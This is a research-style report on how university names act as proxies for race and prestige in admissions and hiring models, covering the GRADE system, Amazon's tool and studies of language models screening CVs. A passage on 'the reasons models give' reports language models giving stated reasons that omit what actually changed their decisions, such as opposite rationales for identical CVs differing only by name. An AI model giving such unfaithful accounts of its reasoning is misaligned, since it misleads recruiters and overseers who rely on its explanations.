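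If the target is job performance, the score tends to stay the same instead. An employer sees only the work of the people it hires, so rejecting a college's graduates produces no evidence about them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes this as one of five kinds of loop in which decisions affect later stages of the process. If a model overrates a university, the employer hires its graduates and their work can correct the score, but the employer may never find out that a university is underrated. In the pool, group B would bear more of these uncorrected errors if they affected universities outside the top tier.

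Decisions can also change who applies. Pagan and colleagues discuss a model of college admissions in which members of a group with a low admission rate become discouraged and stop applying, and the group may eventually disappear from the applicant pool. The selection rate would then be misleading, because it counts only people who apply. In other feedback loops, a decision changes the outcome being predicted or the applicant's record. A lender that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky makes default more likely. An employer that gives less training to hires with low scores could cause the weak performance that its model predicted. Admission to a prestigious master's programme adds a credential to the applicant's record that the next employer's model can score.

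A feedback loop can create a disparity even if the first version of a model had none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a proof by Ensign and colleagues about predictive policing, in which software sends patrols to areas where it expects crime. The patrols make arrests, the arrests become training data, and predictions that started out unbiased can grow increasingly skewed. In hiring, a rejection does not directly generate evidence against a university unless the model is trained to predict the hiring decision itself. But an employer whose first few hires from a small college happened to do badly could still stop hiring there and never learn that those hires were unrepresentative.

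Pagan and colleagues note that feedback can also reduce bias. If an employer reserves some places for applicants from low-scored universities and retrains its model on how all its hires perform, an underrated university's score can recover. The loop through the training data disappears if outcomes are available for all applicants, regardless of the decision. A university could come closer to this by tracking how rejected applicants did elsewhere, although the comparison would be imperfect because those applicants would have had different teaching.

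## What did the GRADE system at the University of Texas do with applicants' universities?

From 2013 to 2019, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin sorted its PhD applicants with a statistical model called GRADE, short for "graduate admissions evaluator". The model was trained on the admissions committee's past decisions, and an applicant's last university was among its most heavily weighted features. GRADE is the best-documented case of a school score in real admissions because its developers, Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, published the formulas.

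The department wanted to save time because applications had almost tripled from about 200 a year in the early 1990s, and at least two professors still read every file. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) trained the model, GRADE, on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, then used it to score the 588 that arrived for 2013. It learned to predict whether the committee would admit or reject an applicant. The data did not include how admitted students later did.

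The other features included grades, research area, residency status, preferred adviser and scores on the GRE, a standard test for graduate admissions. The developers also reduced each applicant's letters of recommendation to 50 numbers that summarised the words in them. They dropped statements of purpose, which did not improve the predictions, and had no reliable way to extract publications or awards. The features contained so little direct evidence of research ability that the applicant's university was bound to be a useful predictor.

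### How GRADE scored a university

Applicants in the training data had attended 714 universities, about one for every two applicants, so most universities can have sent only a few people. A separate yes-or-no feature for each university would have given the model almost nothing to learn from. Waters and Miikkulainen instead gave each university one number, the log odds that the committee would admit someone from there. The odds are the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection, and their logarithm is negative when rejection is more likely.

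For a university with few past applicants, the raw odds are unreliable, and with no past admissions their logarithm does not exist. The developers therefore used a beta-binomial model, which in effect adds some imaginary past applicants to every university's record, α of them admitted and β rejected:

school log odds = ψ(α + number admitted) − ψ(β + number rejected)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. For whole numbers, the difference between two of its values is a sum of fractions. If α = 1 and β = 9, for example, every university starts with one imaginary admission and nine imaginary rejections. A university with no past applicants then scores −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8), or about −2.72.

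| University's past record | School log odds | Smoothed admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| No applicants | −2.72 | 10.0% |
| 0 admitted of 5 | −3.18 | 6.7% |
| 1 admitted of 2 | −1.83 | 16.7% |
| 30 admitted of 100 | −0.95 | 28.2% |

The smoothed rates in the last column use the school-score formula from the start of the report, with k = 10. GRADE's developers instead set the prior to match the admission rate for universities with two or fewer applicants, so the scores of little-known universities were pulled toward that rate rather than the rate for everyone. An applicant from a college that the committee had never encountered therefore started with the average record of other obscure colleges. If the committee had admitted few people from those colleges, the applicant started at a disadvantage, whatever their own college was like.

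How much this mattered depends on the weight the model gave the feature. Waters and Miikkulainen describe that weight as one of the highest but do not report its value. With a weight of 1, the difference of 2.23 between the second and fourth rows would give the applicant from the well-known university about nine times the odds of admission of an otherwise identical applicant. With a weight of 0.5, the odds would be about three times as high. Five rejections in a row lowered a previously unseen university's score by 0.46, which at a weight of 1 would cut the next applicant's odds by 37%.

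The weight on school scores may have been too high. Waters and Miikkulainen describe no step that excluded an applicant's own result from their university's score. Without one, a university's only applicant would have a school score of −1.72 if admitted and −2.83 if rejected (with the same illustrative prior), so the score would partly reveal the outcome the model was being trained to predict. The model would then rely on school scores more than their usefulness for new applicants justified.

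GRADE's developers also surveyed professors in the department who knew the universities in various parts of the world, and drew up lists of "elite" and "good" institutions. Every other university was labeled "other". The model used these labels both alone and in combination with undergraduate grades, GRE scores and research area, which allowed the kind of interaction between grades and prestige described earlier. The fitted model gave an extra boost to students with very high grades from elite universities. Because GRADE ranked everyone's grades on a single scale, the boost may have compensated for harder courses or stricter marking.

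Neither encoding used race, but both could carry information about it. The developers did not publish the lists, so it is unknown whether they included any HBCU. An HBCU missing from the lists would have counted as "other", and if it had sent few applicants, its log odds would have stayed close to those of obscure colleges in general. Most of the ethnic effect probably involved foreign universities, though. International students earned 56% of computing PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2006/07, according to the Computing Research Association (CRA). For them, a school score works much like a global ranking and separates applicants partly by country.

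### What the score changed

GRADE converted each applicant's predicted chance of admission into a score on the professors' own scale, which ran up to 5, based on how the applicant ranked among all past and present applicants. The score determined how closely one of the committee's nine members had to read the file.

| GRADE score | Applicants in 2013 | Category | Reading required |
|---|---|---|---|
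| Above 4.4 | 27 | Likely admit | Check |
| 3.83 to 4.4 | 148 | Possible admit | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Likely reject | Check |

A full review took about 20 minutes, and a check took about a fifth of that. In a check, the reviewer looked at the model's score and at information the model lacked, such as publications, awards and the reputation of the letter writers. The instructions also mentioned unusual home institutions, so the developers knew that the school score could misjudge an unfamiliar university. After a check, reviewers did a full review only if they disagreed with the score. The committee then took a second look at 103 applications that were near the borderline or on which a reviewer and the model had clearly disagreed.

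The model had marked 440 files for checking, but only 362 of the 588 applicants received just a check, so reviewers must have given about 78 of the marked files a fuller reading. The department estimated that the whole process took 145 hours, compared with 549 under the old system.

A low school score could therefore cost an applicant most of a professor's attention even though a human made every decision. It could also affect what the professor thought while reading. With each score, GRADE displayed the applicant's two strongest and two weakest attributes. To measure the strength of an attribute, the program replaced it with the value from every other applicant in turn and averaged the resulting predictions:

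strength = predicted chance with the applicant's own value − average predicted chance with other applicants' values

If an applicant's university was among the factors that lowered the prediction most, the reviewer would see it listed as a weakness before reading the file.

### How well GRADE predicted the committee's decisions

The committee admitted 92 applicants in 2013, or 15.6%. GRADE predicted 87.1% of the decisions correctly, but a program that rejected everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. In numbers of people, that is about 512 correct predictions against 496. (Waters and Miikkulainen give the number of rejections as 546, which does not fit 588 applicants and 92 admissions. The correct figure must be 496, which also matches their percentage.)

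"GRADE: Machine Learning Support for Graduate Admissions" acknowledges that accuracy means little when most applicants are rejected, and instead reports how well the model did at the extremes. The model could pick out about a tenth of the admitted applicants without including anyone the committee rejected. It could also identify about half of the rejected applicants, or roughly 248 people, with almost no mistakes. But the "likely reject" category held 413 people, so around 165 of them had scores in a range where the model sometimes placed applicants the committee wanted.

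When GRADE and the professors disagreed, GRADE usually gave the lower score. The gaps were largest for files that GRADE scored between 1 and 2 and reviewers scored between 2 and 4, perhaps because the reviewers could see publications. The committee still rejected many of these applicants, so the errors often made no difference to the outcome.

These results also somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. Reviewers in 2013 could see its score, and when a reviewer checked a score and agreed with it, the developers counted the human score as identical to the model's. The 2012 season was a better test because reviewers did not see GRADE's output, but the published accuracy figures are for 2013.

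### What a zero weight on ethnicity shows

Waters and Miikkulainen also tried giving the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. All three received zero weight, which they took as an indication that "UTCS [the department] admissions decisions are based on academic merit". *The Diverse Cohort Selection Problem* (2017) describes a similar check, in which a graduate admissions classifier included sex and country of origin partly to find out whether it had picked up biased decisions.

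The check is reasonable, but GRADE's way of fitting weights makes a zero hard to interpret. Of the model's 427 features, 369 had zero weight, including applicants' grades from graduate school, which professors choosing PhD students presumably considered.

GRADE produced so many zeros because it used an L1 penalty. The fitting procedure minimises this total:

prediction error + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the weights)

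Every bit of weight has a cost, set by λ, so a feature gets some only if it reduces the prediction error by enough to pay for it. Koh, Kim and Boyd (2007), in *An Interior-Point Method for Large-Scale ℓ1-Regularized Logistic Regression*, state the exact condition for a zero. For a feature that simply marks membership of a group, it works out as follows:

|number of the group admitted − number the other features predict| ≤ λ

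The condition for a zero weight depends heavily on the size of the group because its threshold is a number of people, not a percentage. Waters and Miikkulainen chose λ by testing different values on held-out data and did not publish it, but suppose it was 5. For a group of 500 applicants, a zero weight would then mean that the committee's admission rate was within 1 percentage point of what the group's grades, test scores and other features would predict. That would be good evidence against a large direct penalty. For a group of 30, the weight could be zero even with a gap of almost 17 points.

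Thirty is a plausible guess at the number of Black applicants in GRADE's training data. According to CRA, African Americans earned 1% or 2% of computing PhDs each year from 1993/94 to 2006/07, and 2% of 1,467 is 29. The number was still small in 2025, when CRA listed 360 Black applicants to computing PhD programmes, in a pool where international applicants outnumbered domestic ones by more than four to one. At GRADE's overall admission rate of 15.6%, the predicted number of admissions among 30 applicants would be about 4.7. If the committee had rejected all 30, the shortfall would still be less than 5, and the weight on being Black would be zero.

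A school score makes a zero weight on race even more likely, because the score is learned from the same decisions. Suppose λ is only 3, the other features predict 4.7 admissions from the group of 30, and the committee admits one. The shortfall of 3.7 exceeds λ, so the model gives race a negative weight. If the model also has a school score, and several of the 30 attended colleges whose graduates the committee had often turned down, the prediction might fall to 3. The shortfall would then be 2, which is below λ, so the weight on race would be zero even though the committee's decisions had not changed. Later applicants from those colleges would face part of the same disadvantage through their low school scores.

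This substitution is strongest when two features contain nearly the same information. Zou and Hastie (2005) explain in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that an L1 penalty tends to keep only one of a group of highly correlated features, and that the choice can be arbitrary. Race and university tier are not that closely related, as the invented pool of 1,000 applicants showed, but a university's name nearly identifies an applicant's national origin. If a committee marked down applicants from one country, that could clearly lower the scores of that country's universities without affecting the weight on national origin.

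Economists and regulators sometimes test whether a feature is a proxy by adding the protected characteristic to the model and seeing whether the feature's weight falls, an application of the omitted-variable formula. GRADE's developers came close to running this test. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, warns that the test is unreliable for models trained with an L1 penalty. If two features predict the target equally well, training may give either one a weight of zero, so the result can depend mostly on chance.

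A preference for models with few features is not neutral between groups either. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) compares many models that predict about equally well and finds that requiring fewer features narrows the range of possible group outcomes. In its salary data, every scoring system with fewer than 20 non-zero weights disadvantaged women. GRADE had 58 non-zero weights, and nobody has reported whether its sparsity helped or harmed any group.

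If the zero was accurate and the committee did treat applicants of different races alike when the rest of their files matched, then omitted race was not a source of the weight on universities. A preference for well-known universities could still have been. In the invented pool, the model that used only the tier treated both groups alike within each tier, so race would get zero weight with or without a penalty. The selection rates still differed, at 22% and 14%.

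Statisticians call the underlying mistake included-variable bias. If a researcher controls for the feature that produces a disparity, the disparity disappears from the results. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of redlining, the historical practice of refusing mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even though lenders discriminated through the neighbourhood. GRADE's test controlled for the university in the same way. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the committee had good reason to prefer some universities, because a fair comparison must control for legitimate qualifications. A model of the committee's decisions cannot show whether those preferences were justified.

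### Criticism and retirement

GRADE attracted little notice outside the department until late 2020, when its developers agreed to give an online talk to physicists at the University of Maryland. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reports that Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, criticised the system on Twitter on 30 November, the day before the talk. While Waters and Miikkulainen were speaking, their department tweeted that it had stopped using GRADE and was "aware of the potential to encode bias into ML-based systems like GRADE".

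The university later gave a different reason for retiring GRADE, saying that changes in data and software had made it hard to maintain. Both reasons may be true. The public criticism came after the department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, so it cannot have caused the retirement. The radio programme Texas Standard corrected its story on that point.

Critics interviewed by Inside Higher Ed, a news site, argued that race and gender could enter the model through other parts of an application, and that it might undervalue HBCUs and women's colleges. The school-score formula could do this to at least any college whose graduates the committee had rarely admitted. Musthafa also objected that GRADE ignored the personal statements and letters that let applicants with weaker grades make their case. GRADE did ignore the statements, but it used the letters, though only as patterns of words.

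Steve Rolston, who chaired Maryland's physics department, complained that the University of Texas had captured whatever biases its committee had in 2013 and kept using them. His complaint assumes that the model never changed, but the developers had expected the training data to grow every year with the committee's new decisions. If the department never retrained the model, the old preferences stayed fixed for seven admissions cycles. If it did retrain, the new data came from professors who had seen GRADE's scores, which creates the kind of feedback loop described earlier. Rolston also doubted that human review offered much protection, because a professor who has just seen a low score will read the file differently. The university replied that GRADE only organised the work and that at least one faculty member evaluated applicants at every stage.

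Miikkulainen defended the system to The Register, arguing that the zero weights meant reviewers had not used gender or ethnic origin. He added that few techniques for measuring bias were available in 2013. The more elaborate methods were indeed scarce then, but comparing average scores by group required none of them. Manish Raghavan, then a doctoral student at Cornell who studied bias in algorithms, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody seemed to have made that comparison.

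The 2013 paper contains no scores, review times or admission rates by race, and no later publication appears to have supplied them. The AI Incident Database's *University of Texas at Austin PhD applicants of marginalized groups* describes the harm only in terms of critics' concerns. Whether GRADE widened, narrowed or reproduced any racial gap in the committee's decisions is therefore unknown. The department could have measured how much universities contributed by averaging, for each ethnic group, how far an applicant's university raised or lowered the prediction. The program already calculated that number for each applicant, so the averaging would have taken only a few lines of code.

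## Do language models that screen CVs treat a college as a sign of race?

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool was an early sign that software could penalise applicants for their college's name. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the project, who did not name the colleges. The tool also penalised CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

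Amazon's tool was much simpler than today's language models. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past CVs, most of which came from men. The omitted-variable formula shows why such a model could penalise a women's college. If women are a fifth of all applicants and everyone from one college is a woman, the share of women is about 80 points higher among that college's applicants than among the rest. A 10-point disadvantage for women in past outcomes would then become a penalty of about 8 points on the college's name.

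Amazon edited the programs to ignore these terms, but the people involved knew that other terms could have the same effect. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. The tool's results were close to random, and how much harm it did is unclear. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone, while Amazon said that recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

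### How a language model reads a college's name

If a model uses a university's rank as a column of data, a developer can inspect the weight on that column or delete it. A language model instead converts each fragment of a CV's text, including the university's name, into a long list of numbers called activations. It revises these numbers through dozens of layers before it answers, for example, "Yes" or "No" to an interview. Any of the name's associations can affect the numbers, so a developer has no single weight on rank to inspect.

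A model's response to a university's name can differ a good deal from any published ranking. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, asked four versions of ChatGPT in June 2024 to suggest an opening salary offer for a new Google employee. Naming Harvard as the employee's university raised the offer by about $7,100 on average, compared with naming no university. Three of the four versions also raised it for graduates of Hogwarts, the wizard school in the Harry Potter books. Cambridge State University, a diploma mill that Louisiana closed in 1998, drew higher offers on average than UCLA, perhaps because the models confused it with the University of Cambridge.

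Their list included several HBCUs and other universities with similar U.S. News ranks, so the two groups can be roughly compared with rank held constant. The table shows how much more or less each version recommended for the HBCU graduate than for the other graduate.

| HBCU and comparison university (rank) | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
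| Howard (115) and Arizona (115) | +$1,781 | +$1,073 | +$2,957 | +$2,608 |
| Florida A&M (170) and Alabama (170) | −$1,793 | −$1,367 | +$110 | −$672 |
| North Carolina A&T (280) and Louisiana Tech (304) | −$1,092 | −$913 | +$2,010 | −$67 |

Both GPT-3.5 versions recommended less for two of the three HBCUs, while GPT-4 Turbo recommended more for all three. The universities in each pair differ in location, size and many other ways, so no single figure isolates the effect of race. But the universities were the same for every version, and their ranks cannot explain why the differences changed sign between versions.

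### Howard and Morehouse against Georgetown and Emory

The most direct test of whether language models treat a college as a sign of race is in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks anonymised 111 real CVs from information technology workers and added a line describing the applicant as an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either an HBCU (Howard in Washington or Morehouse in Atlanta) or a predominantly white university in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). Four language models then decided whether to interview each applicant for a job at Meta. The prompt included text from Meta's careers page and one of four instructions against discrimination.

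All four models favoured the HBCU affiliates. The table shows the results averaged over the four instructions, alongside those from a version of the test in which names indicated race. Positive numbers are percentage points in favour of Black applicants or HBCU affiliates.

| Model | Gap from names | Gap from colleges | College gap after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10 | 8 | −2 |
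| Gemma-3 27B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 12 | 8 | −1 |

Mistral, for example, recommended interviews for about 62% of the CVs with an HBCU line and 54% of the same CVs with a Georgetown or Emory line. The adverse impact ratio for the Georgetown and Emory CVs is 0.88.

Prestige alone would probably have produced the opposite result, because Georgetown and Emory rank well above Howard in U.S. News. Something else about the HBCUs must have outweighed it, and the effect of race may be larger than the measured gap if prestige narrowed that gap. The two models with the largest gaps from names also had the largest gaps from colleges, as one would expect if both gaps came from inferred race. That pattern could also partly reflect acceptance rates. Those two models accepted just over half of the CVs, while the other two accepted more than 80%, so they must have had many applicants close to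 the line, where a small preference could change the decision.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region and academic focus. Their main evidence that the models were inferring race is a second experiment, in which they edited race out of the models' activations.

### Editing race out of a model

A list of activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Text about Black people and text about white people tend to produce points in slightly different places, and the line from one group's average to the other's gives a "race direction". Karvonen and Marks found this direction using short invented scenarios from an earlier study. The scenarios covered decisions such as hiring and credit, and used names rather than colleges to indicate race.

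At each layer of the model, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each coordinate of the result by its standard deviation, so that the most variable coordinates would not dominate, and scaled the whole to a length of 1. This gave the race direction, u. They then measured how far along u each group's average lay and took the midpoint, b. When the model read a new CV, they moved every activation v to that midpoint:

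edited activation = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the distance of v along the race direction. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses two. Let u = (0.6, 0.8), v = (5, 5) and b = 2. The activation lies 7 units along u (0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5), which is 5 more than b. Subtracting 5u, or (3, 4), leaves (2, 1), which lies 2 units along u. The edit doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to u. If a Howard CV and a Georgetown CV produced activations that differed only along u, the edit would make those activations identical.

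The edit covered every text fragment and every layer, and treated gender the same way. It reduced the college gap to about 2 points or less in all four models. The direction came from names in unrelated text, so this reduction suggests the models had inferred race from the colleges. A preference based only on the colleges' courses or locations should have remained after the edit.

This result falls short of proof because the race direction may contain more than race. Names common among Black Americans appear in training text alongside particular cities, social classes and diversity programmes, and the edit would remove some of those associations too. Besides changing the gap, the edit raised the share of college CVs that Gemma-3 12B accepted from about 54% to 69% and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 73.2% to 69.5%. A useful control would be a pair of colleges that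 differ in rank but have similar racial makeup. If the race edit did not change the gap between them, it would be much harder to argue that the edit had only made the model less responsive to colleges.

Similar work on smaller models gave less consistent results. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) located a set of race-related directions instead of one. Removing them reduced a measure of racial bias in Gemma's admissions decisions by 81%. In hiring, replacing each applicant's race representation with the average over all races reduced it by 38%. With LLaMA, their methods worked for admissions but not for hiring. When they removed 500 random dimensions from Gemma, the model rejected everyone. This also closes the gap between groups, so a smaller gap is an improvement only if the model still makes sensible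 decisions.

### From favouring white names to favouring Black names

The preference for HBCU affiliates is the reverse of what experiments with human employers usually find. In a field experiment at 108 Fortune 500 companies, applicants with distinctively white names received callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than applicants with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated that design in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, testing 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of applicants each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name.

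The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by between 0.6 and 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. The other two favoured Black names by about 0.4 points, which could be chance given the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues think the change came from adjustments developers made to models after the initial training. That is plausible and fits the change between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo in the salary experiment, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023.

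Education was identical within each pair, so these results show how a model responds to race, not to a college. An HBCU's name could trigger a weaker version of the same response, since it is less certain evidence of race than an applicant's distinctive name. In three of Karvonen and Marks's four models, the college gap was indeed smaller, at about two thirds to three quarters of the name gap.

Newer models may respond less, or at least differently. The models in the HBCU test date from early 2025 or before, whereas Gao and colleagues tested four from 2026. Among those four, GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no racial gap, but GLM-5.1 still favoured Black names by 1.6 points. Recruiters would have to test a current model to know how it treats Howard's name.

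### Prestige without race

A language model can also respond to a college's prestige itself. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of association at once. They took 400 pairs of CVs and job descriptions from 40 occupations and made 80 versions of each by changing the applicant's name and college. Twelve models rated each match from 1 to 10, producing 384,000 scores. The colleges were Ivy League universities, HBCUs, women's colleges and lesser-known universities such as Eastern Michigan.

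Iso and colleagues conclude that recent models show little bias by gender or race, but that "implicit biases concerning educational background remain significant". Their figures for HBCUs look much less worrying. In GPT-4o, the average difference between an HBCU and an Ivy League university was zero in all three groups of occupations. In GPT-4 Turbo the largest was 0.008 points, and in Llama 3.1 it was 0.03 points, in favour of HBCUs. The first LLaMA model showed differences of up to 0.46 points, but it could barely distinguish suitable CVs from unsuitable ones.

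The conclusion and the figures differ partly because they measure different things. The headline result counts the occupations in which a model showed an educational effect of any size. By that count, bias rose from 20% of occupations in Llama 3 to 40% in Llama 3.1. Averaging across occupations can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. The published coefficients also leave out the lesser-known universities, where a pure prestige effect would be easiest to see.

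The zeros are also weak evidence that the models ignored race. Iso and colleagues estimated them with an L1 penalty, which can shrink small effects to zero, as it may have done in GRADE. A model might also mark an HBCU down for being less prestigious than Harvard and up for its association with Black students, so that the two effects roughly cancel. Karvonen and Marks's comparison used Georgetown and Emory, which are less prestigious than Harvard, so prestige would have hidden less of the racial effect. Finally, the CVs in the larger study had names that already suggested ethnicity (Zulu and Twi names for Black applicants), so the college could add little information about race.

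Experiments can separate the effects of prestige and race by varying universities and names independently. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for peer review, in which experts judge research papers before publication. GPT-4o-mini assessed ten papers many times with invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or two less selective public universities nearby. A low-prestige university reduced the score by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. A Black author's name reduced these scores by 0.2% and 0.3% respectively. The share of reviews recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2% for authors from low-prestige universities, but this increase was only just statistically significant.

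Ethnicity may still play some part in this comparison, because one of the public universities, California State University, Stanislaus, has a mostly Hispanic student body. The comparison also covers only one model and a task other than hiring. But the paper was the same whichever university appeared on it, so prestige could not have been evidence of the paper's quality. On a CV, a degree might give an employer information that the rest of the CV does not.

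For applicants from abroad, prestige is hard to separate from nationality. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) separates them by comparing a prestigious and a less prestigious university in the US (MIT and Framingham State) with a similar pair in Latin America (the National Autonomous University of Mexico and the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador). Four models scored otherwise identical candidates from 0 to 10. Across all tasks, prestige added 0.19 points and a US location added 0.13. In hiring, prestige added 0.16 and a US location added 0.19, so a model given the names of foreign universities may disadvantage applicants by country even if it isn't given a ranking.

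Changing the candidate's name between English, Latin American and Arabic versions made no statistically significant difference. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache take this to mean that training has removed measurable discrimination by name but not by prestige. Their evidence about names is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the confidence interval for Arabic names runs from −0.02 to +0.20 points, which includes effects as large as the one they found for prestige. They also did not test African American names.

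If recent models do penalize graduates of less prestigious colleges and also favor applicants they identify as Black, the combined effect would differ among Black applicants. An HBCU graduate might be favored because the college's name signals race but penalized because the college lacks prestige. About nine in ten Black students attend other institutions, and a Black graduate of a little-known state university would receive the penalty with no offsetting benefit from the college's name. An audit that compared only HBCUs with other colleges would miss this difference among Black applicants.

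### The reasons models give

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often leaves out what changed the decision, so it may not show how a college affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations of three models that had favoured one racial group when names indicated race, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in the reasoning for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed.

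One of those CVs described an IT specialist with a long career in the military. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview on the grounds that the government experience would transfer to a technology company, but when the name was Todd Baker, it rejected him and listed the same background as a weakness. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only that one.

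Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of check. Their program creates two versions of an application that differ in one attribute and collects the cases in which the decision changes. They counted the attribute's influence as unstated if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of those cases. Five of the seven models they tested favoured Black applicants in hiring by about 3 to 5 points without usually citing race as a reason. In university admissions, four favoured minority applicants by about 3 to 6 points. Grok 4.1 Fast, by contrast, often commented on the race that a name suggested.

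Explanations are even harder to interpret when they mention a college, because colleges are acceptable to mention. If a model praises an applicant's "strong education at Howard", a reader cannot tell whether the college counted for its teaching or as a sign of race. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not catch a model that cites a proxy instead of the group itself.

### Why the same model can give different results

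The setting of a test can affect the result as much as the choice of model. The models in Karvonen and Marks's study treated Black and white names almost equally when given a bare job description and an instruction against discrimination. Adding Meta's name, locations and company culture to the prompt produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in favour of Black applicants in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps remained when the researchers deleted several phrases about diversity from Meta's text, which might have explained why the models favoured Black applicants.

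Asking the models to reason briefly before answering largely removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only about the top 10% of applicants. Under one version of that prompt, GPT-4o recommended 12.6% of applicants with Black names and 6.3% of those with white names. This gap of about 6 points is smaller than some of the others, but the adverse impact ratio is 0.5, reflecting the effect of strict cut-offs described earlier. Karvonen and Marks tested these prompts with names, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to colleges. Still, it would be unwise to clear a model after testing it with one simple prompt.

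In another of Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's experiments, the gap between colleges depended on where the candidates had published. Candidates from MIT scored 0.53 points higher than those from Guayaquil if both had published in a little-known journal, but only 0.15 points higher if both had published in *Nature*, one of the most prestigious scientific journals. The shrinkage formula predicts a smaller gap when there is better evidence about the person. The smaller gap could also be a ceiling effect, because the MIT candidates with a *Nature* paper already scored close to 8 out of 10.

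Removing college names from CVs would not prevent a model from inferring ethnicity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes a test on anonymised CVs that differed only in the languages the applicant spoke, for 98 jobs with no stated language requirement. Every model tested preferred some language groups to others by more than chance could explain. The preference is not necessarily ethnic, because languages can be useful at work even when an advertisement does not ask for them. But Arcuschin and colleagues found that one model, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points in hiring, and a follow-up test suggested that this went beyond a general preference for people who speak several languages.

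## Does a university's prestige predict how well its graduates perform?

Committees and language models both respond to a university's name, and whether they should depends partly on what the name predicts. Graduates of prestigious universities may do better on average simply because those universities admitted strong students. The name can still help a selector identify able applicants, but a higher average alone does not show that it adds anything to what the selector already knows from their grades, test scores and quality of work.

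How much prestige adds depends on three correlations: between prestige and performance (r_p), between a test and performance (r_t), and between prestige and the test (r_pt). In a linear model that uses both features, with everything measured in standard deviations,

weight on prestige = (r_p − r_t × r_pt) / (1 − r_pt²)

Suppose prestige has a correlation of 0.2 with performance and 0.4 with test scores, and test scores have a correlation of 0.4 with performance. In a model that uses prestige alone, prestige has a weight of 0.20. Adding test scores reduces that weight to 0.04 / 0.84, or about 0.05, because prestige predicted performance mainly through the higher test scores of people at prestigious universities.

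### Earnings after a selective college

Most research on the value of a prestigious degree uses earnings, which are available for large numbers of people in tax and social security records. *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College* (Dale and Krueger, 2002) compared US students who had applied to, and got into, similar colleges but chose different ones. Those who attended more selective colleges later earned about the same as those who did not, although students from low-income families earned more if they had attended a more selective college.

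Dale and Krueger (2011), in *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career*, repeated the work with government earnings records for people who entered college in 1976 and 1989. They controlled for the average SAT score of the colleges each student had applied to, since students who apply to selective colleges often have strengths that their scores don't measure. With this control, the earnings advantage of attending a selective college fell to roughly zero for most students. It remained large for Black and Hispanic students and for those whose parents had less education.

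The economist Caroline Hoxby, quoted in *Hoxby vs. Dale-Krueger on the Selectivity Premium*, considers this approach "much less credible" than others. It relies on people who turned down a more selective college, and their reasons for doing so, such as a scholarship or a firm career plan, may also have affected their earnings.

Even if Dale and Krueger are right, a college's name could still help an employer, who can't see where else an applicant applied. If able and ambitious people mostly end up at selective colleges, an employer can infer something about an applicant's ability from the name, even if the college did nothing to increase that ability.

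Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, linked admissions records to tax records and compared applicants who got into Ivy Plus colleges from the waiting list with those who did not. Other Ivy Plus colleges did not favour the applicants who got in, as they should have if the most able had been picked. This suggests that the choices depended on things like an orchestra's need for a particular instrument.

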